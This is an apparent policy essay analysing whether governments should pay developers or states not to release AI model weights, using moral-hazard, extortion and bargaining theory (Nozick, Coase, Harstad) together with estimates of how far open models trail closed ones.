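# Paying Actors Not to Release AI Model Weights: Moral Hazard and Extortion

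## What is being bought, and when the price is extortion

A restraint payment is a benefit, such as money, access or sanctions relief, that a government or coalition (the payer) gives an actor (the holder) in return for not publishing the weights of an AI model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, and an open release puts them online for anyone to download. The holder may be a company, a state or anyone else with a copy of the weights and the means to publish it.

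Some models may help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and many of the developers who could publish such models work outside the payer's jurisdiction. A government that cannot forbid a release might still pay to prevent it. One objection is moral hazard, the economists' term for a change in behaviour caused by a payment itself. Here, the fear is that more actors who see the deal will try to become someone worth paying. Another is extortion, a demand backed by a threat to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise choose to do. How serious either danger is depends on what the holder of the weights would have done if no payment were available.

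### Why release is final, and why one is enough

A developer that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can watch for abuse, refuse requests, fix faults or cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* cites the reporter Tony Peng's remark that published weights spread around the world within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes technical limits on fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour) as infeasible for open-weight models, so users can remove any training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Hedlin (2026) makes the same point in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* and adds that the developer has no "kill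 switch".

The payer wants the weights never to be released, but the holder can sell only its own inaction, one day at a time, and keeps a copy throughout.

Release also gives some people more power than others. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that some open models run on a personal device, but the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that people who download a model can use it but can't develop it further, which is less frightening than if every downloader could become a frontier laboratory. When estimating the harm a deal avoids (E), a payer should count only the people who could run the model.

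How much is at stake depends on the gap between open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how in biological work, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. So a deal with one open developer cannot keep a capability rare for long once several others are close behind it.

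Paying developers not to release weights has a weakest-link problem, because a dangerous capability becomes public as soon as any one holder publishes a model that has it. The others' restraint then achieves very little. Suppose five developers each hold a model above the level that worries the payer, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its bargain. The chance that all five models stay private is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten developers, it is about 35%. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a parallel argument about building advanced AI. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next actor caught up.

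The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because holders do not decide independently. Most of the strongest open developers answer to a single government, which could bind them all with one instruction. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. If that is right, a payer could stop every holder it knows about from releasing weights and end up with worse information about the holders it does not know about.

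### Who could publish, and what their governments allow

Most of the capable open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, as well as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama, which are both named in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. The usual European example is France's Mistral. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) groups Mistral with Meta as developers that regulators should take care not to overburden.

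Webster argues that the Chinese government has not yet resolved a tension between openness and security. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, but in the same speech he also called for security and controllability. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Webster also argues that Beijing certainly can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 shows that officials did not find those releases unacceptably risky. For a payer, this means the Chinese state is in effect a second holder of every Chinese model, with a veto that the company does not have.

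On October 16, 2026, two months after Webster's article, China's commerce and science ministries shifted the balance somewhat by proposing to add 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that they forbid or license. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the weights of a model that crosses any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters (individual weights), or a place among the world's top ten on some measure of capability or use. By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model has crossed the first threshold, but four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, have crossed the second.

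The draft restricts open release much less than it seems to. Technology already in the public domain, including through open-source publication, is exempt, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that "automatic authorization" may be available for open-sourced technologies that would otherwise need a licence. An interim duty to register exports took effect immediately, but it is not yet settled which activities it covers. According to ChinaTalk, a line on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-sourcing. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

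The US government has so far left open-weight models alone. At a closed-door meeting on August 4, 2026, White House officials told developers that a new programme of voluntary safety tests would not cover these models. Reports differ on which models are exempt. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes an exemption for the models of Chinese rivals, while The Business Times reports one for open-weight models in general. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), whose headline says that the review excludes American open-weight models, adds that an exempt model might face review later if it achieved a breakthrough in capability. All three reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House has not published the framework. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not banned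 Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve. An American payer would thus be offering money for restraint that its own government does not ask of anyone, without a standard pre-release test of how dangerous a given model is.

### Has anyone paid?

There is no public record of anyone being paid not to release model weights, and no government has formally proposed such a payment. The closest published ideas involve paying for something else.

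The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers states general benefits for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and adds economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. The benefits reward a state for taking part in a halt to development and are not tied to any particular set of weights. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review other treaty proposals and find that they rely mainly on limits to training compute and audits of developers. They discuss incentives as one of five supporting processes. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* suggests tax credits, grants and liability protection for developers on condition that they release responsibly, so a company could receive all of these and still publish all its weights.

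Hedlin proposes paying for release instead. He wants the US government to promise American laboratories tens of billions of dollars for frontier open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Publishing weights would then earn money, so anyone who later wanted to pay an American laboratory to withhold them would first have to match the subsidy.

Perhaps no one has offered to pay because few people in politics want open weights stopped. Astral Codex Ten describes a July 2026 open letter supporting open weights, signed by Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and over a hundred others, and finds nobody willing to lead the opposition. It predicts that governments will act after the first modest disaster and that using political capital earlier would fail. The weakness of waiting is that released weights can't be recalled, so a ban after a disaster would stop the next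 release but leave the models behind the disaster in circulation.

### Four bargains that look alike

Restraint payments do very different things, although they all look the same from the outside because someone is paid and no weights are released. Most fall into one of four cases.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was lawful and, as far as anyone knows, something the company wanted to do for its own reasons. If a government had paid Moonshot to keep K3 private, it would have been compensating the company for a real loss, the release value C, which is whatever the holder itself gains by publishing. In this case C is above zero, and a payment between C and the harm avoided could leave both sides better off.

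By contrast, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Alibaba had released the newest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. They mention no payment. If a government had paid Alibaba in October to withhold the weights, the whole sum would have been a subsidy to a firm that was not going to publish them anyway.

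There is no public example of extortion by a developer, but a speculative essay helps show where the line is. pipnet's *What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model* imagines that Anthropic builds a model able to find holes in everyone's software and sells Google, Microsoft and others a preview period in which to fix theirs. The essay stresses that it describes no actual product or plan. It concludes that this would not be extortion, because the company will release the model regardless and the harm does not depend on the negotiation. It would be extortion if the company would otherwise have kept the model closed, because it makes its money from closed access, but told the same customers to pay or see the weights published. The release would then serve only to punish them for refusing. In that case C is below zero, since publishing would give away the company's own product.

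The last case is a demand from someone who stole the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reportedly leaked before its open release. The report mentions no ransom. If the leaker had asked for one, Meta could easily have refused, because it was about to publish the model anyway and paying would only have kept the weights private until then. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have much more leverage, but still could not prove that he had deleted his copy.

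### The baseline test

These cases can be sorted by their baseline, which is what the holder would have done if payment had never been possible. Moonshot would have published, so paying it changes the outcome. Alibaba would not have published and made no threat. The imagined extortionist would not have published either, but threatens to unless it is paid. The baseline can differ from what the holder would do if the payer refused. A developer that has announced "pay or we publish" may well publish after a refusal, if only to keep its word, so a payer that looked only at the consequences of refusing would mistake the extortionist for Moonshot.

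The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic version of this test in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. On his account, a conditional proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the recipient's choice worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. If the weights were going to be released anyway, the holder is making an offer, because the payer loses nothing by refusing and gains by paying. If the weights were going to stay private, the proposal is a threat, because refusing leaves the payer worse off than if the holder had never made it.

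Nozick noticed that "expected" can mean two things here, either what people predict or what morality requires. Where the two differ, he suggested using whichever course the recipient of the proposal would prefer. With model weights, the recipient is the payer, who always prefers no release. If publishing a dangerous model is wrong, then no release is the morally expected course, and even Moonshot's lawful plan becomes a threat once the company names a price for dropping it. If publishing is permissible, or a public service, as the signatories of the July letter claim, the same proposal is an offer. One therefore can't classify a deal this way without first settling the argument about open weights.

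The case of the thief shows that the moral baseline is still needed. Suppose he stole the weights out of conviction and always meant to publish them. The predictive test would class his demand for money as an offer, which is absurd, because he had no right to publish. For thieves, then, entitlement decides whether the demand is an offer or a threat. For lawful holders, the predictive baseline is the better guide to moral hazard, because it tracks whether the payment changes what the holder does and whether the holder got it by making a threat. It does not settle whether the holder behaves well.

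This is harder to judge when the actor is a state. If Beijing told Washington it would stop the flow of Chinese open models in return for an end to American controls on chip exports, the predictive test would treat this as an offer to end a practice, because Chinese companies already publish such models with their government's tolerance. Many in Washington would surely call it blackmail. They would have a stronger case if Beijing first stopped the releases and then proposed to resume them.

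### Coase and the rancher who threatens

Economists have also studied this problem. The Coase theorem, named after Ronald Coase and based on his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*, holds that if bargaining is free and rights are clear, the two parties to a harm will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them the law favours. In the standard example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher has the right to let them roam, the farmer will pay him to keep fewer, provided that the crops saved are worth more than the beef lost. Paying a developer such as Moonshot to withhold weights it wanted to release is the same kind of bargain.

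A rancher who would lose money on a third steer can still threaten to buy one unless the farmer pays him. G. A. Mumey raised this kind of difficulty in a 1971 re-examination of the theorem, and George Daly and J. Fred Giertz took up the subject in 1975 in *Externalities, Extortion, and Efficiency*. Threats use up resources, even if one can defend the theorem by saying that the payment only moves money and leaves the output of beef and crops unchanged. The rancher has to make his threat believable, perhaps by buying the animal, and the farmer spends money on fences and lawyers. Coase made a similar objection in his 1988 essay *Blackmail*, arguing that a blackmailer puts effort into gathering information only to suppress it for a fee, when the same effort could have produced something of value.

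The comparison between cattle and model weights holds up well as far as waste is concerned. Training a large model costs a fortune, and training one in order to be paid for not publishing it is close to a pure loss. The comparison fails on reversibility, which favours the holder of weights. A farmer who doubts the threat can refuse, watch the third steer arrive, and still pay to have it removed. A payer who doubts a threat to publish and refuses has nothing left to bargain for if the weights are released, because publication can't be undone.

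### What the payer can see

The baseline test is sound but very hard to apply, because the payer cannot observe what a holder would have done without payment. It can only ask, and the holder has an interest in saying that it was about to publish. Suppose a payer thinks there is a 25% chance that a company would publish if left alone. The company says it will. A company that never meant to publish would say the same if it hoped for money, so the announcement provides no information and the estimate should stay at 25%. On average, the payment prevents a quarter of the harm it seems to prevent. If the weights stay private, no one can tell later whether the payment was the reason.

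A company's past releases are better evidence than its statements, though the Qwen case shows how quickly that record can become outdated. Alibaba had one of the most downloaded families of open models in the world, and anyone who judged by its record would have predicted another release. Instead, its newest flagship came out closed, and the reason is not clear. The decision followed the draft export controls by about a month, and Ding and Anderson set it beside moves by Tencent and Moonshot to cut the hacking ability of their newest models, but Alibaba may also have wanted to sell access. The payer has to estimate the chance of release while conditions are changing, and new rules can raise or lower that chance. ChinaTalk points out that because the draft exempts whatever is already public, companies have a reason to rush out models that would cross the thresholds before the rule is final.

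Despite this uncertainty, most open releases are clearly not threats. A threat is directed at someone and sets a condition, and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published their models without asking anyone for anything. Their motives are ordinary commercial ones. Webster notes that open releases attract attention, which helps Chinese start-ups find investors and staff, and bring business to China's cloud services. Webster also cites the shortage of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. A company short of chips gains when other people run its model on their own machines. ChinaTalk adds that the companies have given up revenue to gain trust and brand recognition.

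The typical holder today therefore has a positive C and makes no demand, so a payment would count as compensation. But a payer ought to be careful about which of its own losses it counts. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 shook investors' confidence in the American lead in AI. A government that paid to prevent that would be protecting its companies from a cheaper competitor, and the developer could reasonably reply that underselling a rival is neither a threat nor a harm that anyone owes it money to avoid.

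## How the price of restraint is set, and why a deal may fail

Once a payer has decided which of its own losses to count, the price of a deal has a lower and an upper limit. The holder won't take less than its release value, C, because it could get that much by publishing. The payer won't offer more than the harm avoided, E. Suppose C is $10 million and E is $100 million. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than a release would. If C were larger than E, no price would suit both, and the holder would publish.

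Where the price falls inside that range depends on who bargains better. Economists often express this as a single number, α, which is the holder's share of the joint gain from a deal:

P = (1 − α)C + αE

With equal bargaining power, α is 0.5, so the price is 55. The holder gives up 10, so its rent, the amount it receives beyond what it gives up, is 45.

A closed developer, whose C is below zero, would accept any positive sum, but it can collect only if the payer believes it would otherwise publish at a loss.

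### What a release is worth to the holder

Developers gain from open release in different ways. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on companies' growing use of Chinese models, reports a breakdown by the analyst firm RedMonk. IBM's open models help it sell consulting and software, Nvidia's help it sell hardware, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to draw customers to their cloud services. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no large business of this kind, so their C is mostly the attention, investment and trust mentioned earlier, which are hard to price.

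The same article reports signs that releasing weights is worth less to some developers than it used to be. Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of the largest Qwen3.8 model while giving away a small one. Developers also wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and their reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial judgement. A payer that bought the first few months of delay from such a developer might be paying for a delay that would have happened anyway.

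C also depends on how much of the harm the developer expects to bear. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of open release, assumes that a developer maximizes its profit minus some share of the harm that follows. If that share is zero, C is the extra profit from publishing. A developer that fears lawsuits or a ruined reputation has a lower C and so would accept a smaller payment.

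Governments can raise C, and some already want to. Hedlin's proposed subsidy for American open models would raise it directly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety and against theft. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. A laboratory that withheld its weights would lose this protection as well as the ordinary benefits of release. If the protection were worth 30 to the laboratory, C would rise from 10 to 40, and the price at equal bargaining power would rise from 55 to 70. If it were worth more than 90, no deal would be possible.

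The proposal limits the damage by requiring models to pass an independent risk evaluation before release, so a laboratory would earn nothing for publishing a model that failed. If the evaluators caught every dangerous model, the reward would not change C for the models a payer most wants to keep private. China's support for open developers is harder to assess. According to @IT, a state fund of about $8 billion and other programmes back Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Beijing treats open weights as a means to its goal of leading in AI by 2030. If a company would lose that support by closing its models, the support is part of its C.

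### What the payer buys is time

E is easy to overestimate. If the payer does nothing, the weights come out today. If it pays, an equally capable open model will still appear sooner or later from someone else. So the payment avoids only the harm done in between:

E = monthly harm × months until an equally capable open model appears × chance that nobody else releases meanwhile

Nobody has a good figure for monthly harm. The number of months is easier to estimate, because several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones.

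In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as each major open model on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights came out. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gaps longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate.

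The gap seems to be longer in hacking, which worries governments more than general ability does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British AI Security Institute's July estimate was four to seven months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the gap was about four months on short, separate tasks and about seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios to test. For most of 2025 its estimate was six to ten months.

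The gap can almost vanish on a particular skill. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests and sells closed models, so it has an interest in the result, though the counts are specific. A payer worried only about this skill would gain very little by keeping a model at Mythos Preview's level private.

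The gap might also widen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, because Washington has tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips and American laboratories are getting better at blocking distillation (training one model on another's outputs). For a payer dealing with a closed laboratory, a nine-month gap would more than double the four-month window and raise E in proportion.

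All these figures measure the distance from the closed frontier, so they suit a payer that wants to stop a leading closed laboratory from publishing. They overstate what the payer would get from Moonshot, whose models already trail that frontier. Paying Moonshot to withhold Kimi K3.1 Pro would have bought only the time until another open developer reached the same level. Raschka's comparison suggests that an American developer might have needed about three months, since closed models reached the level of Amazon's Ergo roughly three months before they reached Kimi's. Other developers may be closer. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* notes that Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro.

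Suppose a release would do $50 million of harm a month and the window is four months. E is $200 million if nobody else releases. If five other holders have equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of publishing within the four months, the chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That cuts E to about $66 million.

This arithmetic slightly understates the expected delay because it treats a rival's release in the last week the same as one on the first day. If the rivals' release dates are spread evenly over the window, the expected delay is about 61% of the four months, and E is about $123 million. The payer can also mistakenly discount twice for the same developers. The four-month figure already accounts for releases by ordinary open developers who are catching up, so the list of "other holders" should include only those who have an equal model today.

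### Whom the delay delays

The monthly harm in the formula is a net figure, because keeping weights private denies them to defenders as well as attackers. Commey tries to work out which group a delay hurts more.

Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic attackers and from the many scattered defenders who maintain software. If the weights stay private, each group may still find an adequate substitute by stealing a model, distilling one or using a foreign release. The time this takes is random, with an average of 1/λ years for a group that finds substitutes at rate λ. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. A release therefore adds to a group's ability, at a date t years ahead, only what the group would still have lacked:

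added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. With Commey's baseline values, a release adds about 0.43 units to sophisticated adversaries at the one-year mark and about 0.47 to defenders. The defenders gain slightly more, because they would have been slower to find another route. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any other route, so they gain nearly the whole of q. Most of the case for paying therefore rests on how much harm the opportunists would do.

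E could even be negative. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, paying a developer to withhold the weights does not deprive the state of anything. The payment is then worthwhile only if the harm from opportunists, plus any lasting harm from having the weights in circulation, exceeds what defenders and ordinary users lose without them.

Commey compares four policies by their total effect on welfare. Controlled access keeps the weights private for good, while a head start lets selected defenders use the model for a while before the public gets it. The other two are open release with safety training and open release with hardly any. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open release with safety training was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open release with hardly any safety training in 6.8%. Controlled access did much better when there was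 more opportunistic misuse. It was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

These percentages depend on input ranges that Commey chose for illustration, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when Commey widened them. A government couldn't use these results to decide whether to pay, but it could learn from them what to measure before paying, such as how fast each group finds substitutes and how many casual attackers a release would equip.

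A paid delay protects anyone only if defenders finish deploying the model before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. At Commey's baseline rates, where selected defenders need about five months on average, a four-month delay achieves this roughly half the time. In a less favourable example, where defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year delay succeeds about 11% of the time, and so does an unlimited one. A payer that buys time without a plan for using it gets much less than E.

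### Harstad's game

Even if E is real and well above C, so that both sides can gain from a deal, the deal may fail. The economist Bård Harstad found a reason for this while trying to explain why rich countries do not simply pay to preserve tropical forests. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013; later version in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2016) introduced what he calls a conservation good, which its owner is tempted to use up but which benefits someone else as long as the owner leaves it alone. His examples include forests, works of art and actual hostages. Unreleased weights fit the definition if "using up" means publishing.

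The game has one holder, one payer and a price P between C and E. Harstad also includes a term D for whatever the payer gains or loses by owning the good. Setting D to zero is simplest, since the payer wants only that nobody publishes the weights. Each round goes as follows.

1. The payer decides whether to pay. If it does, it loses P, the holder gains P, and the game ends.
2. If the payer does not pay, the holder decides whether to release. If it does, it gains C, the payer loses E, and the game ends.
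3. If neither acts, both get nothing in that round, and an identical round follows.

If there is only one round, a holder that has not been paid will release the weights, because C is better than nothing. The payer can see this and pays, because P is less than E.

With many rounds, the holder can wait for payment instead of releasing at once. Both sides value a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of its value today. Suppose δ = 0.9 and, as before, C = 10, E = 100 and P = 55. If the payer were certain to pay in the next round, the holder would wait, because 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 is more than the 10 it would get by releasing now. But the weights would then be safe for the moment without any payment, so the payer would rather delay paying. If the payer were never going to pay, the holder would release at once, and the payer would wish it had paid 55 to avoid losing 100. Nor can release be certain,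 because the payer would then hurry to pay, and a holder that expects payment soon has no reason to release.

So neither side can follow a fixed plan that the other side can predict. What remains is an equilibrium in which each acts with some probability. Let b be the chance that the payer pays in a given round and c (lower case) the chance that the holder releases if it has not received payment. The payer's chance has to leave the holder indifferent between releasing now and waiting one more round:

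C = δ[bP + (1 − b)C], which gives b = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

The holder's chance has to leave the payer indifferent between paying now and risking one more round before paying:

P = cE + (1 − c)δP, which gives c = (1 − δ)P/(E − δP)

With these numbers, the payer's chance of paying in a given round, b, is about 2.5%, and the holder's chance of releasing, c, is about 10.9%, over four times as high. The game lasts about eight rounds on average and ends in a payment only 19% of the time. In the other 81%, the holder publishes weights that the payer would rather have paid 55 to keep private.

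The probabilities are better read as what each side has to believe about the other, since governments don't make such decisions at random. As long as the payer thinks a release in the coming month is possible but fairly unlikely, it can reasonably delay payment. Harstad also shows that no randomness is needed when the good is divisible, since b can then stand for the fraction that the payer buys in each round and c for the fraction that the owner uses up. A developer with a family of models could behave like this by publishing them one at a time. Harstad's example is the legend of the Sibylline books, in which a woman offered the last king of Rome nine books of prophecy, burned three each time he refused her price, and then sold him the remaining three for the sum she had first asked for all nine.

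### Why a higher price makes a deal less likely

The table below applies Harstad's formulas with E = 100 and δ = 0.9.

| C | Holder's bargaining share (α) | Price | Chance of payment per round | Chance of release per round | Games that end in payment | Holder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 19 | 12.3% | 2.3% | 86% | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 55 | 2.5% | 10.9% | 19% | 11.1 |
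| 10 | 0.9 | 91 | 1.4% | 50.3% | 3% | 11.1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 5.6% | 13.0% | 31% | 22.2 |

In the first three rows the price almost quintuples, but the holder gains nothing because the payer pays less often, by just enough to cancel the increase. The payer does worse as the price rises, because its expected loss equals the price whether or not it ends up paying. At a price of 55, the two sides together lose about half of what an immediate deal would have given them.

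This suggests that a tough negotiator on the holder's side hurts everyone and makes the holder less likely to be paid. Harstad's 2011 version of *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* lets the seller name the price. Many prices can then persist, and a seller able to choose among them chooses the highest. If both sides are also patient, the forest is certain to disappear.

Unlike a forest, weights lose value as rivals catch up, which shortens the game. Suppose that C, E and the price all shrink by a fifth each round, which is roughly what a window of a few months implies if a round is a month. The holder now loses more by waiting, so at a starting price of 55 it will hold on only if the chance of payment is higher, about 8.6% per round. The chance of release rises to about 25% per round. The game then lasts about three rounds and ends in payment 27% of the time. The short window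 makes the payer somewhat less likely to delay, but release is still the usual outcome.

### What the holder gains from a stronger option to release

In Harstad's equilibrium the holder's expected payoff is C/δ. If C rises from 10 to 20, that payoff rises from 11.1 to 22.2, a gain of 11.1, whereas the holder would gain only 10 if it simply published. Harstad concludes that an owner has a stronger reason to raise the value of using up the good than it would have if no one cared about conservation. A forest owner could do this by building roads and sawmills, and a holder of weights could do it by lining up cloud companies to host the model, building a base of users who are waiting for it, or lobbying for a subsidy like Hedlin's.

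This is moral hazard, but the effect is fairly small. Someone who intends to publish already has an incentive to raise C, and when δ is 0.9, having a payer increases that incentive by about 11%. The increase disappears as δ approaches 1. This game therefore gives only modest support to the fear that payments will lead holders to spend heavily on their release plans.

Harstad finds that a holder gains nothing by raising E, the good's value to the payer, if the payer remains free to put off paying. Suppose a developer trained its model further in a dangerous skill, so that E rose from 100 to 200. The price would go up to 105, but the payer's chance of paying in each round would fall from 2.5% to about 1.2%, and the holder's expected payoff would still be 11.1.

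If the payer avoids delay by committing itself to pay at once, this protection disappears. The holder receives the price, which at equal bargaining power rises by half of any increase in E, so making a model more dangerous now earns the holder money. An increase in C also raises the price by half its size, which is less than the holder would gain by publishing, so the holder has less incentive than before to improve the release option. The payer has in effect replaced a high risk of release with a reward for developers of dangerous models. Rules that cap the price in advance, discussed in a later section, are one way to avoid that reward.

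The payer might instead try to reduce C, for instance by keeping a foreign developer's models off domestic cloud services. Harstad finds that a timber boycott, a parallel case, hurts the owner more than it helps the buyer. In the table, cutting C from 20 to 10 halves the holder's payoff, from 22.2 to 11.1, but reduces the payer's expected loss only from 60 to 55. A holder with less to gain from release is more willing to wait, so the payer becomes less likely to pay, and the share of games that end in payment falls from 31% to 19%. If the price cannot fall with C, the payer gains nothing from the boycott.

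### Where the game and the real bargain part ways

The pessimistic result depends on some strong assumptions, most of which Harstad acknowledges. The most important is that neither side can bind itself. Harstad shows that a better equilibrium would exist if both sides could keep to a schedule of payment dates. With the numbers above, the payer would pay in round 1, because otherwise the holder would release immediately rather than wait 17 rounds for the next payment date. Harstad sets this equilibrium aside because, after a missed payment, both sides would do better by agreeing to treat the payment as not yet due. A deadline therefore works only if neither side can reopen it. A legislature might manage something like this with an appropriation that expires, though legislatures often extend deadlines.

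The result also requires that the payer can decline to negotiate, because the two sides would settle immediately if it had to. It depends, too, on Harstad's assumption that the holder releases if talks fail. If a failed negotiation left the holder no more likely to release than before, and the two sides still split the gains, the price would fall to C and the payer would pay without delay. Much therefore depends on whether the payer believes that the holder will publish right after talks fail. That is easy to believe of the developers described earlier, who publish routinely.

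Harstad's model also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. A real payer would have to guess C, and the holder would have an incentive to overstate it. If C is equally likely to be 10 or 40, an offer of 20 fails half the time, and an offer of 45 overpays a holder whose C is 10 by 35.

The number of holders matters even more. Harstad extends the game to several sellers in two ways. In one, each forest matters separately, so each bargain is independent of the others. In the other, the buyer needs only one forest to survive, and all the sellers except one cut theirs down immediately. Dangerous weights fit neither case, because the payer needs every holder to refrain. If six developers each have a C of 10, the payer could satisfy them all with as little as 60, which is below an E of 100. But each developer can truthfully tell the payer that the whole 100 depends on its restraint.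 If each bargained on that basis and got 55, the total would be 330, and the payer would do better to pay nobody. Harstad leaves for future research the cases in which the value of one good depends on the others.

Having more payers doesn't help either. If several governments would all suffer from a release, each hopes that another will pay. For a given price, and if each payer stands to lose the same E, the holder releases faster as the number of payers grows. In the example above, release is about 20% faster with ten payers than with one. Harstad thinks that an arrangement with several active payers would be unstable, and that one would end up paying while the others did not. The United States, Britain and the European Union could avoid this by acting as a single payer, if they could agree on how much each contributes.

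A sale also ends Harstad's game permanently, because the buyer takes over the forest. A developer that has been paid not to release its weights still has them, a problem discussed in a later section. Harstad's rental version, in which the payer pays each round, is closer to this situation. In that version, the risk returns in any round when the payer doesn't pay, so the owner eventually uses up the good unless each payment covers a very long time.

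Finally, Harstad's game assumes that the good already exists and has one owner. He says he leaves out how the prospect of payment affects the incentive to take hostages in the first place. The game therefore does not cover whether a deal with one developer would lead others to seek the same, or how much a developer could get for a model it has not finished building.

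## How a partly built capability wins concessions

Governments have bargained over unfinished weapons since at least the 1960s. In 1975 the CIA reviewed how several American allies had used their nuclear programmes in negotiations. It expected more states to "exploit their threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities". A state in a threshold position has nuclear latency, meaning it has the technical ability to build a weapon but has not built one. Volpe (2015) quotes the study in *Proliferation Persuasion* and asks how much latency puts a state in the best position to bargain.

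### Why leverage peaks partway

Volpe counts only states that make an explicit demand and make their nuclear plans depend on whether it is met. This leaves out Iraq, whose scientists could make small amounts of weapons-usable material by 1987, because Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and did not offer to give up that goal in exchange for concessions.

A state that demands concessions for not finishing a capability has to convince the other side that it will finish if refused and will not if the demand is met. Volpe argues that technical progress makes the threat easier to believe and the promise harder to believe.

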